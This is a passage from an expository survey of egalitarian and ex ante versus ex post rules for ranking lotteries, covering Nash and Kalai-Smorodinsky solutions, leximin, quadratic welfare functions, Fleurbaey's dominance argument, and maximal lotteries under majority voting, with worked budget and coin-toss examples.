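$$\frac{u_1-d_1}{m_1-d_1} = \frac{u_2-d_2}{m_2-d_2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the highest utilities that Ann and Bob can get in the set. For the indivisible item, the ideal point is (1, 1) and the line meets the Pareto frontier at (0.5, 0.5), so the members toss a fair coin.

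The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution differs from Nash's when the set is lopsided. If a new rule caps Bob's chance at one half, the Nash solution doesn't change. But the ideal point moves to (1, 0.5), which moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to (2/3, 1/3), so Ann benefits from the limit on Bob.

Within a single bargaining set, we can rank lotteries by the smaller of the two fractions. With two members and a convex set, the solution is the highest-ranked lottery. But the ranking changes with the set because the fractions depend on $m_1$ and $m_2$. Since the solution violates IIA, no fixed ranking of utility combinations can reproduce its choices across all bargaining sets, whether or not the ranking has an expected-utility form.

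Equal fractions can be wasteful with three members. Suppose Cat gets utility 1 if either Ann or Bob receives the item, and 0 if nobody does. If Ann's chance is $p$ and Bob's is $r$, Cat's expected utility is $p+r$. The three members' fractions can be equal only if nobody gets the item. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the solution to any number of people by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Under this rule, Ann and Bob toss a coin for the item, and Cat gets utility 1 whoever wins.

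### Maximin and concave sums

Maximin, a simpler egalitarian rule, scores a lottery by the smallest expected utility of any member. For the item this is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is highest at $q = 0.5$. A lottery with $q = 0.45$ gives Ann 0.45 and Bob 0.55, but maximin ranks it equal to the compromise that gives them 0.45 each. Maximin therefore breaks strong ex ante Pareto as well as independence. Ranking by the smaller Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction gives the same scores here, so it breaks both too.

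Summing a concave function of the expected utilities avoids this problem. A function is concave if each additional unit of utility raises it by less than the one before, as with square roots. The score $\sqrt{EU_1} + \sqrt{EU_2}$ is 1 if either member gets the item for certain and 1.41 for the fair coin. The score rises whenever one member expects more and the other no less, so strong ex ante Pareto holds. With logarithms instead of square roots, the sum gives the same ranking as the Nash product.

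Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, describe a general version of these sums. They use a thought experiment of Harsanyi's in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member. The observer's score for a lottery is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\phi_1(EU_1) + \dots + \phi_n(EU_n)\big),$$

where the functions $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$ convert each member's expected utility before the observer adds them up. If the functions are straight lines, this is a weighted sum. If they curve, the score is no longer linear in the probabilities.

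Both maximin and square-root sums require a common scale for the members' utilities. If we double Bob's utilities, the expected utilities become $(q, 2(1-q))$. Maximin now gives Ann the item with probability 2/3, because Bob needs a smaller chance to reach the same expected utility. The square-root sum gives her the item with probability only 1/3, because the item now adds more to the total when Bob gets it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give each of them probability 1/2.

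Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, rescale each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and score an option by its lowest weighted sum over a set of possible weights. If Ann's weight can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, and Bob has the rest, then giving Ann the item scores 1/3, because that is her lowest possible weight. The fair coin scores 1/2 whatever the weights. The rule is a weighted sum, and so respects independence, if the set contains only one pair of weights, and it becomes maximin if the set contains every pair.

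### Relative egalitarianism and other lexical rules

Maximin is indifferent between (0.45, 0.55) and (0.45, 0.45). A standard remedy is leximin, which compares the lowest utilities first and, if they are equal, moves on to the second lowest, and so on. *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont 2012) applies leximin to expected utilities, scaled so that each member's worst available option has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. This rule ranks the fair coin, which gives (0.5, 0.5), above both sure outcomes, because the lowest utility in each of them is 0.

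Sprumont shows that this is the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

- Strong ex ante Pareto.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if members swap preferences.
- Separability: members who are indifferent between two options do not affect how the group ranks them.
- Independence of inessential expansions: new options do not change the ranking of the old ones unless they change some member's best or worst.
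- Preference for compromise: suppose some members prefer a to b and the rest prefer b to a. If everyone finds c better than the one they like less, and no better than the one they like more, the group ranks c at least as high as the lower-ranked of a and b.

Relative utilitarianism, which adds up the same 0-to-1 utilities, satisfies all of these conditions except preference for compromise. That condition applies even to very poor compromises. For example, an option that gives Ann and Bob 0.01 each counts as a compromise between giving the item to Ann and giving it to Bob. Relative egalitarianism ranks this option above both, although compared with either, one member would lose nearly everything and the other would gain almost nothing.

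Leximin violates continuity as well as independence. The lottery with $q = 0.45$, which gives (0.45, 0.55), ranks above the compromise at (0.45, 0.45) and below the fair coin at (0.5, 0.5). Continuity requires some mixture of the compromise and the coin to be as good as this lottery. But a mixture with any chance of the coin, however small, gives both members more than 0.45 and so ranks above the lottery, while the compromise alone ranks below it.

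A single number per lottery also cannot represent leximin when the members' expected utilities can vary freely. If such a score existed, then for each value $m$ of the lowest utility, the combinations $(m, m+0.1)$ and $(m, m+0.2)$ would have different scores, with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of $m$ could not overlap, because a higher $m$ always wins, so each gap would contain a different fraction. But there are more possible values of $m$ than there are fractions, so no such score exists. Leximin needs a list of scores, compared in order. If the only options are lotteries over who gets the item, a single number is enough. Expected utilities then always add up to 1, so the lowest one determines the other, and leximin gives the same ranking as maximin.

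### Quadratic welfare functions

Concave functions come in endless varieties. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, narrow the choice by asking what follows if a group values fair chances. They assume that the members maximise expected utility and that the group's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies strong ex ante Pareto. In place of independence they require two conditions, both about lotteries L and M between which the group is indifferent:

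- Mixture symmetry: the group is indifferent between an $\alpha$ chance of L with M otherwise, and an $\alpha$ chance of M with L otherwise.
- Randomisation preference: if one member strictly prefers L and another strictly prefers M, the group strictly prefers a fair coin toss between L and M to either.

Independence implies mixture symmetry, since it makes every mixture of L and M as good as L. Independence contradicts randomisation preference whenever such a disagreement arises.

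Epstein and Segal prove that a group's ranking meets all their conditions if and only if a quadratic score represents it:

$$W = \sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,EU_i\,EU_j + \sum_i b_i\,EU_i.$$

The score must also be strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave over the combinations that the members can reach. Strictly quasi-concave means that the midpoint between two different combinations with equal scores has a higher score. This gives the group its preference for a coin toss. The quadratic form gives mixture symmetry: if $u$ and $v$ are the expected utilities from L and M, then

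$$W(\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v) - W((1-\alpha)u + \alpha v) = (2\alpha-1)\,(W(u) - W(v)),$$

and the right-hand side is 0 when the two scores are equal.

A simple family for two members is

$$W = \lambda(EU_1^2 + EU_2^2) + 2\,EU_1EU_2,$$

with $\lambda$ at least 0 and less than 1. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the score approaches the square of the sum of utilities, which ranks lotteries as the sum does. At $\lambda = 0$ it is twice the Nash product. The product of two members' gains is also the square of their average gain minus the variance between them, so it balances the size of the gains against their inequality.

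The two-person Nash product therefore satisfies Epstein and Segal's conditions as long as every outcome gives both members a positive gain. When some gains are 0, it can violate strong ex ante Pareto.

With three members, the product is cubic and fails mixture symmetry. The gains (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of the first and a 1/4 chance of the second gives expected gains with a product of 10.16, but swapping the chances raises it to 10.72.

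Square-root sums fail mixture symmetry even with two members. The outcomes (1, 16) and (9, 4) both score 5. A 3/4 chance of the first and a 1/4 chance of the second gives expected utilities of (3, 13) and a score of 5.34, while swapping the chances gives (7, 7) and 5.29. Epstein and Segal would regard this as a bias. They argue that if the group is indifferent between two outcomes, the competing claims balance, so the group has no reason to favour one side when it sets the odds. But they accept that any strictly quasi-concave score can express a concern for fair chances, so a group with this concern could reject mixture symmetry and use square roots.

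### Ex post rules

Suppose the group scores each outcome by adding the square roots of the members' utilities, then averages those scores over the outcomes of a lottery. Each outcome's score is the same in every lottery, so the group maximises expected utility and satisfies independence. The score is 1 whoever gets the item, so the coin flip also scores 1. The compromise scores $2\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 1.34. The group therefore chooses the compromise, although both members expect 0.5 from the coin flip and only 0.45 from the compromise, which violates ex ante Pareto.

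The table applies each rule to the same options. The quadratic rule uses $\lambda = 0.5$, and in the rule with variable weights, Ann's weight can range from 1/3 to 2/3. Relative egalitarianism has no single score, so its row lists the utilities from lowest to highest.

| Rule | One member gets the item | Fair coin | Sure (0.45, 0.45) | Best $q$ | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | Independence |
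| Kalai-Smorodinsky, smaller fraction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Independence, strong ex ante Pareto |
| Smallest expected utility | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Independence, strong ex ante Pareto |
| Square roots of expected utilities | 1 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 0.5 | Independence |
| Lowest sum over a range of weights | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Independence |
| Quadratic | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.5 | Independence |
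| Relative egalitarianism | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.5 | Independence, continuity |
| Average of square roots in each outcome | 1 | 1 | 1.34 | Any | Ex ante Pareto |
| Sum of utilities | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Any | None |

All the ex ante rules that break independence rank the coin first, the compromise second and the sure gifts of the item last. The ex post rule ranks the compromise first and the coin and the sure gifts equally below it. The sum also ranks the coin and the sure gifts equally, but ranks the compromise last because its total is lower.

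### Fleurbaey's argument for the ex post approach

An ex ante group that prefers the coin to the compromise knows that the coin will produce (1, 0) or (0, 1), and it ranks both below the compromise. It therefore chooses an option that is certain to give a result it considers worse than the compromise. This violates a condition called dominance. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, considers violating dominance a more serious failure than departing from expected utility.

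Fleurbaey's example is a change in climate that will either help the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, well-being is distributed much worse than it would be without the change. If everyone has a good enough chance of being on the winning side, nobody's expected utility falls, and an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless. Suppose the decision-maker could consult an adviser who shares the same values and knows which scenario will happen. In either scenario, the adviser would recommend preventing the change, so the decision-maker can follow that advice without knowing which scenario will happen.

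A group that favors equality may depart from its members' unanimous preferences. Fleurbaey compares a coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4) with a sure (2, 2). Both members are indifferent, since each expects 2 either way, but only because neither knows who will lose. An observer who cares about the distribution and not about names already knows everything relevant about the result, since one person will have 4 and the other 0 however the coin lands. Once informed, the loser would prefer (2, 2) and the winner would not. By choosing (2, 2), the group gives priority to what the worse-off member would want with full information.

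Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, apply the same idea to public health. They discuss a 2009 decision about mammograms by the US Preventive Services Task Force as a case where the policy with the higher expected value for each person may be substantially worse for those who end up worst off.

Averaging square roots has a drawback of its own. Suppose Ann and Bob can both have 1.9 for certain, or take a gamble that gives both of them 4 on heads and 0 on tails. Both prefer the gamble, which is worth 2 to each, and neither option creates any inequality. The average of the square-root sums is nevertheless 2 for the gamble and 2.76 for the sure option. Fleurbaey considers it hard to justify overruling the members here, and proposes scoring each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent. This is the utility level that would be just as good for the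 group if every member had it. With square roots, it is

$$e(u_1,u_2) = \left(\frac{\sqrt{u_1}+\sqrt{u_2}}{2}\right)^2.$$

The gamble now scores 2, the average of 4 and 0, which is more than the sure 1.9. The outcome (1, 0) scores 0.25, so the group still prefers the compromise to the coin flip.

Fleurbaey proves that a continuous ranking must average such equivalents if it satisfies dominance and follows the members' unanimous preferences whenever there is no risk or everyone bears the same risk. Dominance allows us to replace every outcome with its equal equivalent. Everyone then faces the same gamble, so the group ranks gambles by the members' common expected utility. The average of the members' utilities is one possible equivalent, so a group that adds up utilities also meets these conditions.

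If the group is averse to inequality, however, this approach makes one person's choices depend on others who have no stake in them. Suppose Bob has 2 for certain, and Ann can either have 2 or take an even chance of 4.2 or 0.2. Ann prefers the gamble, which is worth 2.2 to her, and Bob is unaffected. The group's score is 2 without the gamble and 1.93 with it, so the group refuses. If Bob had 0 instead, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.55, and the group would let her gamble. Present choices likewise cannot affect past generations, yet their well-being could alter what we should do about future risks. Fleurbaey shows that only a weighted sum avoids this dependence while keeping dominance. His exact condition for avoiding it is that the group must follow any subgroup whose members all prefer a risk that they share equally, when everyone else faces no risk.

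### The ex ante reply

A defender of ex ante rules can question whether (1, 0) after a fair toss is the same result as (1, 0) by decree. Epstein and Segal argue that Ann and Bob have equal claims before the toss, but not after Ann has won it. On their view, the group may rank the compromise above giving Ann the item outright, but not above giving it to her after she wins a fair toss. If so, the group does not choose something it will later rank lower. The dominance argument depends on the assumption that the utilities in each outcome include everything relevant. Fleurbaey states this assumption and accepts that the utilities should include a fair chance if it matters.

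The point about information can also be disputed. Nobody can tell Ann and Bob in advance who will lose, so neither has an informed preference against the coin when they choose. Fleurbaey replies that in most practical cases risk is ignorance of facts that already exist, but concedes that someone who believes the world is truly indeterministic would resist this description. How we describe the members also matters, since Ann expects 0.5 from the coin while "whoever loses the toss" expects 0. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the usual definition of ex ante Pareto is incomplete and considers two ways to complete it, one of which makes the principle equivalent to a version of utilitarianism.

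Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, allow the evaluation of an outcome to depend on what might have happened instead. Dominance is then much less restrictive, because the group can count a fair toss as part of the result. They find more acceptable rules, but the main conflict remains. If the group also wants to evaluate parts of the population separately, it must still choose between giving priority to the worst off and respecting the members' own preferences about risk. They also report that averaging an ex ante score with an ex post one typically violates both ex ante Pareto and dominance. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, continue looking for a way to include fair chances in the ex post approach.

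The two sides disagree about which condition to give up, but neither disputes the mathematics. Grant and colleagues show that, with three or more members and some mild conditions on how varied their preferences are, only a utilitarian observer can both sum functions of the members' expected utilities and average equally distributed equivalents.

### Which rankings need another formula

Suppose all members satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms and agree on the probabilities, and the group has a single ranking of all lotteries over a given set of outcomes. If that ranking depends only on the members' expected utilities, it respects Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that expected utility can represent the ranking if and only if some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities ranks the lotteries in the same order.

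A simpler test works for continuous and strictly quasi-concave scores, such as the Nash product with positive gains, sums of square roots, and Epstein and Segal's quadratic functions. Expected utility fails to represent the group's preferences if and only if the group is indifferent between two lotteries that give the members different expected utilities. A coin toss between two such lotteries ranks above both, which violates independence. If there is no such pair, every reachable combination of expected utilities has a different score. This is possible only if the combinations form a single point or a line along which the score keeps rising, and expected utility can reproduce that order.

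Disagreement among the members is not enough to cause a conflict with expected utility. If the only outcomes are (1, 3) and (2, 2), Ann prefers the second and Bob the first. The Nash product rises steadily from 3 to 4 as the second becomes more likely, so expected utility ranks the lotteries the same way if the group's utilities are 0 for the first outcome and 1 for the second.

Maximin needs a non-expected-utility representation whenever it ranks a mixture above both of its parts, as it does for the item. But if Ann has the lowest expected utility in every lottery, maximin follows her preferences, which are an expected-utility ranking. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has no fixed ranking across bargaining sets, so we consider its ranking within a single set. Relative egalitarianism also violates continuity, so representing it generally requires several scores compared in order.

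An ex post rule that averages one number per outcome always has an expected-utility representation, however strongly it penalises inequality. Harsanyi's theorem implies that such a rule violates Pareto indifference unless its ranking matches that of a weighted sum. An ex post rule that does not average may fall outside expected utility. Fleurbaey describes an ex post version of leximin that first compares the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off, then that of whoever ends up second worst off, and so on. It satisfies independence but violates continuity. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) also construct rankings that always satisfy dominance but do not always have an expected-utility form.

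## What ranking of lotteries does majority voting imply?

Majority voting needs no utility numbers. The members compare two options, and the one with more supporters wins. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat rank three options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | b | c |
| Bob | b | c | a |
| Cat | c | a | b |

Ann and Cat prefer a to b, Ann and Bob prefer b to c, and Bob and Cat prefer c to a. A utility function for the group would need $u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a)$, which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. This cycle involves only sure outcomes, so it arises however the members rank lotteries, even if all three maximise expected utility.

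Voting directly on lotteries doesn't help. Even if the members maximise expected utility, every lottery loses a majority vote to some other lottery. If a lottery gives some probability to a, Bob and Cat both prefer a lottery that moves a little of it to c. Likewise, a majority prefers to move probability from b to a, and from c to b.

In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) extend majority voting to lotteries in another way, which always leaves at least one lottery unbeaten. They use a generalisation of expected utility that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed.

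### A number for each pair of options

Instead of one number for each outcome, Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility has a number $\phi(a,b)$ for each pair of outcomes, which is positive if the agent prefers a to b. "Skew-symmetric" means that swapping the outcomes changes the sign, so $\phi(b,a) = -\phi(a,b)$. "Bilinear" means that the number for two lotteries p and q is an average over pairs of outcomes:

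$$\phi(p,q) = \sum_a\sum_b p(a)\,q(b)\,\phi(a,b).$$

The agent prefers p to q if and only if $\phi$ has a positive expected value when we draw one outcome from p and, independently, one from q. Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, credits Germain Kreweras with first describing this formula, in 1961. According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), the formula keeps the continuity of expected utility but drops transitivity and independence.

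Expected utility is the special case in which $\phi(a,b) = u(a) - u(b)$. Because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1, the double sum then reduces to

$$\phi(p,q) = \sum_a p(a)u(a) - \sum_b q(b)u(b) = EU(p) - EU(q).$$

Differences in utility add up, so in this case $\phi(a,b) + \phi(b,c)$ always equals $\phi(a,c)$. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026) gives one example that satisfies this equation and one that violates it. In the first, $\phi(a,b) = 3$, $\phi(b,c) = 1$ and $\phi(a,c) = 4$, which are the differences between the utilities 4, 1 and 0. In the second, $\phi(a,b) = 2$, $\phi(b,c) = 1$ and $\phi(a,c) = -1$. The agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so no utilities can represent these preferences.

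### Arrow's conditions without transitivity

Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn every combination of members' rankings into a group ranking. Its two main conditions are a Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of any set of options to depend only on how the members rank those options. Nash's condition of the same name instead concerns removing options while the members' preferences stay fixed. Arrow proved that with three or more options, a rule that meets both of his conditions and always produces a transitive ranking must be a dictatorship.

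Brandl and Brandt apply both conditions to lotteries. Their Pareto condition is strong ex ante Pareto. Their version of Arrow's independence requires the group's ranking of lotteries over a set of options to depend only on the members' rankings of those same lotteries. They also require anonymity, which rules out dictators because the group's ranking can't depend on which member holds which preferences.

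They drop transitivity. Transitivity is usually required because a group whose preferences form a cycle may have no best option. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that if preferences over lotteries are continuous and convex, even if they contain cycles, every closed convex set of lotteries contains at least one that no other lottery in the set beats. Convexity means, for example, that an agent who prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of them to the third. Brandl and Brandt show that choosing these unbeaten lotteries is also consistent: a lottery chosen from a large set remains a choice in any smaller convex set that contains it, and a lottery chosen from each of two sets remains a choice when the sets are combined. SSB utility can represent exactly those preferences that are continuous and convex and satisfy a further symmetry condition.

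Their theorem assumes at least five options and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences. An anonymous rule can then satisfy Arrow's two conditions only if each member's $\phi$ is 1, 0 or −1 for every pair of options. The group's $\phi$ must be the sum of the members'. For two options a and b, this sum is the majority margin, the number of members who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Brandl and Brandt call this rule pairwise utilitarianism. To compare two lotteries, we can imagine drawing an option from each and picking a member at random. The group prefers the lottery whose option the member is more likely to favour.

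The strength of members' preferences between a and b does not affect how the group ranks lotteries between them. A member who prefers a wants as much probability on a as possible, whether the preference is strong or weak, so the member's ranking of these lotteries contains no information about how strong the preference is. Arrow's independence prevents the rule from using the members' other preferences to measure strength.

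Relative utilitarianism does use them. In an example from the same paper, one member has utilities of 1, 0 and 0 for a, b and c, and another has 1/3, 1 and 0. Their utilities sum to 4/3 for a and 1 for b, so the group prefers a. If the first member's utility for b rises to 1/2, the sum for b becomes 3/2 and the group prefers b, although neither member has changed their ranking of a, b or any lottery between them. This cannot happen if every preference counts as 1, however strong it is.

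### How members must rank lotteries

A member whose $\phi$ takes only the values 1, 0 and −1 prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better outcome. If such a member ranks a above b and b above c, they are indifferent between getting b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, because the toss is as likely to turn out better than b as worse. An expected-utility maximiser with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for a, b and c would prefer b. So the members in this theorem do not generally maximise expected utility.

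Their preferences among lotteries can even be cyclic when their ranking of the options is not. Suppose Ann ranks a, b, c and d in that order and considers three lotteries:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| R | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

P gives a better outcome than Q with probability 3/5, and R gives a better outcome than P with the same probability. Q gives a better outcome than R with probability 2/5, when Q produces a, and a worse one with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. So Ann prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, a cycle known as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries based on this paradox to look for such cycles in an experiment. Brandl and Brandt cite the results as significant evidence that people compare lotteries in this way.

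If the members do maximise expected utility, ranking lotteries by majority margins can violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat all want an item worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the alternative is a substitute worth 0.2 to each of them. Whoever would get the item, the other two prefer the substitute, so the substitute wins every comparison by two votes to one. It therefore also ranks above an equal lottery for the item. Yet all three members prefer the lottery, which gives each an expected utility of 1/3. There is no such conflict for members of the kind the theorem requires, who would all prefer the substitute because the lottery gives each a 2/3 chance of missing out on the item.

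### Dividing a budget

Brandl and Brandt illustrate their rule with 100 delegates who must divide a national budget between four departments. Four parties have each made a proposal:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The delegates rank the proposals as follows, from best to worst:

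- 25 delegates: A, B, C, D
- 20 delegates: B, A, C, D
- 45 delegates: C, A, D, B
- 10 delegates: D, B, C, A

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, a margin of 40. B beats C and C beats A, each by 55 to 45, a margin of 10. D beats B by 10 but loses to A and C by 80 each. Every proposal loses to at least one other.

The delegates can also combine proposals. For example, half of A and half of B would give education 35%. Mathematically, such a mixture is the same as a lottery, with shares in place of probabilities. Suppose a mixture has shares x, y and z of A, B and C. Its margin is $-40y + 10z$ against A, $40x - 10z$ against B and $-10x + 10y$ against C. If x and y are equal and z is four times as large, all three margins are 0. The shares are then 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and we can check them against each proposal:

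| Against | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| B | 6.67 | 0 | −6.67 | 0 |
| C | −1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 13.33 | −1.67 | 53.33 | 65 |

No single proposal beats the mixture, and neither does any other mixture, because another mixture's margin against it would be a weighted average of the totals in the last column. The resulting budget gives 25% to education, 26.7% to transportation, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military.

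In a cycle of three, each proposal's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's large victory over B benefits C. Suppose ten of the delegates who rank B first now put A above B. The margin between A and B rises to 60, and the shares of A, B and C become 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4. A's share has fallen by a quarter even though more delegates now prefer it to B.

Brandl and Brandt point out that the example also has limits as a model of public finance. Their assumptions do not allow for diminishing returns to larger investments or for departments whose work complements each other's.

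### Why some lottery is always unbeaten

To see that such a mixture exists for any set of margins, imagine a game in which two players each choose an option. The second player pays the first the margin by which the first player's option beats the second's, or receives payment if the margin is negative. If the players choose at random, using lotteries p and q, the average payment is $\phi(p,q)$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that

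$$\max_p \min_q \phi(p,q) = \min_q \max_p \phi(p,q).$$

The left side is the highest average payment that the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest average payment to which the second player can limit the first. The game is the same for both players, so the second can guarantee as much as the first, which makes the right side the negative of the left. Since the two sides are also equal, both are 0. Some lottery $p$ therefore has $\phi(p,q) \geq 0$ for every lottery $q$, which means that no lottery beats $p$.

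This is called a maximal lottery. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets probability 1. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that there is only one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and none of them is indifferent between options. With an even number there may be many. When Ann and Bob both claim an indivisible item, for instance, each outcome gets one vote, so the margin is 0 and every lottery is maximal, including the fair coin, which the Nash product ranks first.

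Another argument for maximal lotteries is Brandl and Brandt's proof that, under some technical conditions, no other rule satisfies two kinds of consistency. Under population-consistency, if two electorates would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Composition-consistency applies to near-duplicates that every voter ranks next to each other. The group must first treat them as a single option, then divide that option's probability as it would if they were the only choices. For example, if the single option would get 1/2, and a vote between its two versions would give them 2/3 and 1/3, they should get 1/3 and 1/6. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes maximal lotteries as a target for training language models.

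However, adding a new option can raise the probability of an existing one. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two of three voters prefer A to B, so B has probability 0. Adding a third option, C, that creates a cycle raises B's probability to 1/3. A group with a fixed expected-utility ranking would give B no probability if it ranked B strictly below A and A was available, whatever else was available.

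### If everyone must maximise expected utility

In a separate theorem, Brandl and Brandt require both the members and the group to satisfy the vNM axioms. Anonymity and Arrow's two conditions are then compatible only if each member divides the options into at most two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With at least four options and enough variety in the possible preferences, the only remaining rule is approval voting. It ranks lotteries by the group's expected utility, where the utility of an option is the number of members who approve of it.

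Part of the proof shows why a third level leads to a contradiction. Suppose Ann ranks a above b above c, Bob ranks c above a above b, and everyone else is indifferent. Ann and Bob disagree about a and c, and anonymity and Arrow's conditions imply that their opposing preferences cancel out, so the group is indifferent between a and c. The same is true of b and c. An expected-utility group with these indifferences must also be indifferent between a and b. But Ann and Bob both prefer a to b and everyone else is indifferent, so by Pareto the group must prefer a to b.

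This case cannot arise with two levels, because if Ann prefers both a and b to c, she must approve of a and b equally. The majority margin between any two options is the difference between their numbers of approvals. The group's $\phi$ is therefore a difference of utilities, so majority voting and expected utility agree.

This result is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which allows the weights to change when the members' preferences change. Arrow's independence condition restricts such changes because it links the group's rankings across different combinations of members' preferences.

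### The money pump

A well-known objection to cyclic preferences is that they make an agent easy to exploit. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines the general form of this objection as the claim that an agent that violates a supposed requirement of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

Suppose the delegates have adopted A. An outsider offers to replace A with C, then C with B, and finally B with A, for a small fee each time. A majority favours each exchange, so the delegates end up with A again after paying three fees.

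Delegates who foresaw this could refuse the first exchange, but foresight does not always prevent a loss. Suppose the outsider announces a sequence of up to three offers, which ends when the delegates accept one. The first is to keep A and pay a small fee, the second is to switch to B, and the third is to switch to C. If the delegates refuse all three, they keep A for free. They know they would accept the last offer, since a majority prefers C to A. At the second offer, they would therefore be choosing between B and C, and they would take B. So at the first offer, they are choosing between keeping A for a small fee and switching to B, and they pay the fee.

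Brandl and Brandt reply by quoting Fishburn's remark that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world, because it assumes that preferences over money are transitive. They also observe that in the pump the agent chooses only between pairs of options, never from all their mixtures at once. If the agent could choose from all the mixtures, it could pick its favourite and would have no reason to exchange it.

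The second reply works for delegates who can adopt a plan and keep to it. Considering all the possible results of the three offers together, they would choose the mixture with shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which gives no weight to paying the fee. Allowing mixtures at each step does not help, because a majority prefers pure C to any mixture of C and A, pure B to any mixture of B and C, and A with the fee to any mixture of that and B. If the mixture is a budget, it stays mixed after the vote, but a lottery produces A, B or C, and a majority then wants to replace the result.

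Fishburn goes further and denies that cyclic preferences are irrational, even for an individual. He cites a 1954 study by Kenneth May in which 62 college students compared three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner was better than one of the others on two of the three attributes, and 17 students had preferences that followed this cycle. Such examples make cyclic preferences understandable, but people who hold them can still be exploited.

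### Comparison with the Nash product

The Nash product's ranking violates independence but is transitive. When majority preferences cycle, no formula that scores each lottery separately can represent them, because a would need a higher score than b, b than c, and c than a. We need a formula that compares two lotteries at a time.

A cycle also breaks independence. In the vote between Ann, Bob and Cat, the group prefers a to b. Now mix each equally with c. Adding up the margins gives

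$$\phi\left(\tfrac12a+\tfrac12c,\;\tfrac12b+\tfrac12c\right) = \tfrac14\left(\phi(a,b)+\phi(a,c)+\phi(c,b)\right) = \tfrac14(1-1-1) = -\tfrac14,$$

so the group prefers the mixture that contains b. Even without a cycle, expected utility fails unless the margins add up. If all three members rank a above b above c, every margin is 3, but the margin between a and c would have to be 6. The group is then indifferent between b and a coin toss between a and c, yet if we mix each of these equally with c, it prefers the mixture that contains b.

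The two rules also select lotteries for different reasons. The Nash product can rank a lottery above every outcome it can produce, but pairwise utilitarianism never does. By skew-symmetry, $\phi(p,p)$ is 0. It is also the average of p's margins against its own possible outcomes, so those margins cannot all be positive. The delegates' mixture only ties with A, B and C, but they choose it because nothing beats it, whereas each of the three proposals loses to another.

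## Is a group irrational if it strictly prefers to toss a coin?

The Nash product, like most other ex ante rules, ranks a fair coin toss for an indivisible item above giving the item to either claimant. A group that maximises expected utility cannot have this strict preference for randomising. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether the preference counts against the group or against the independence axiom.

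### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised the issue as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, present it with a medical example. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can toss a fair coin or simply give the kidney to Ann:

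| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
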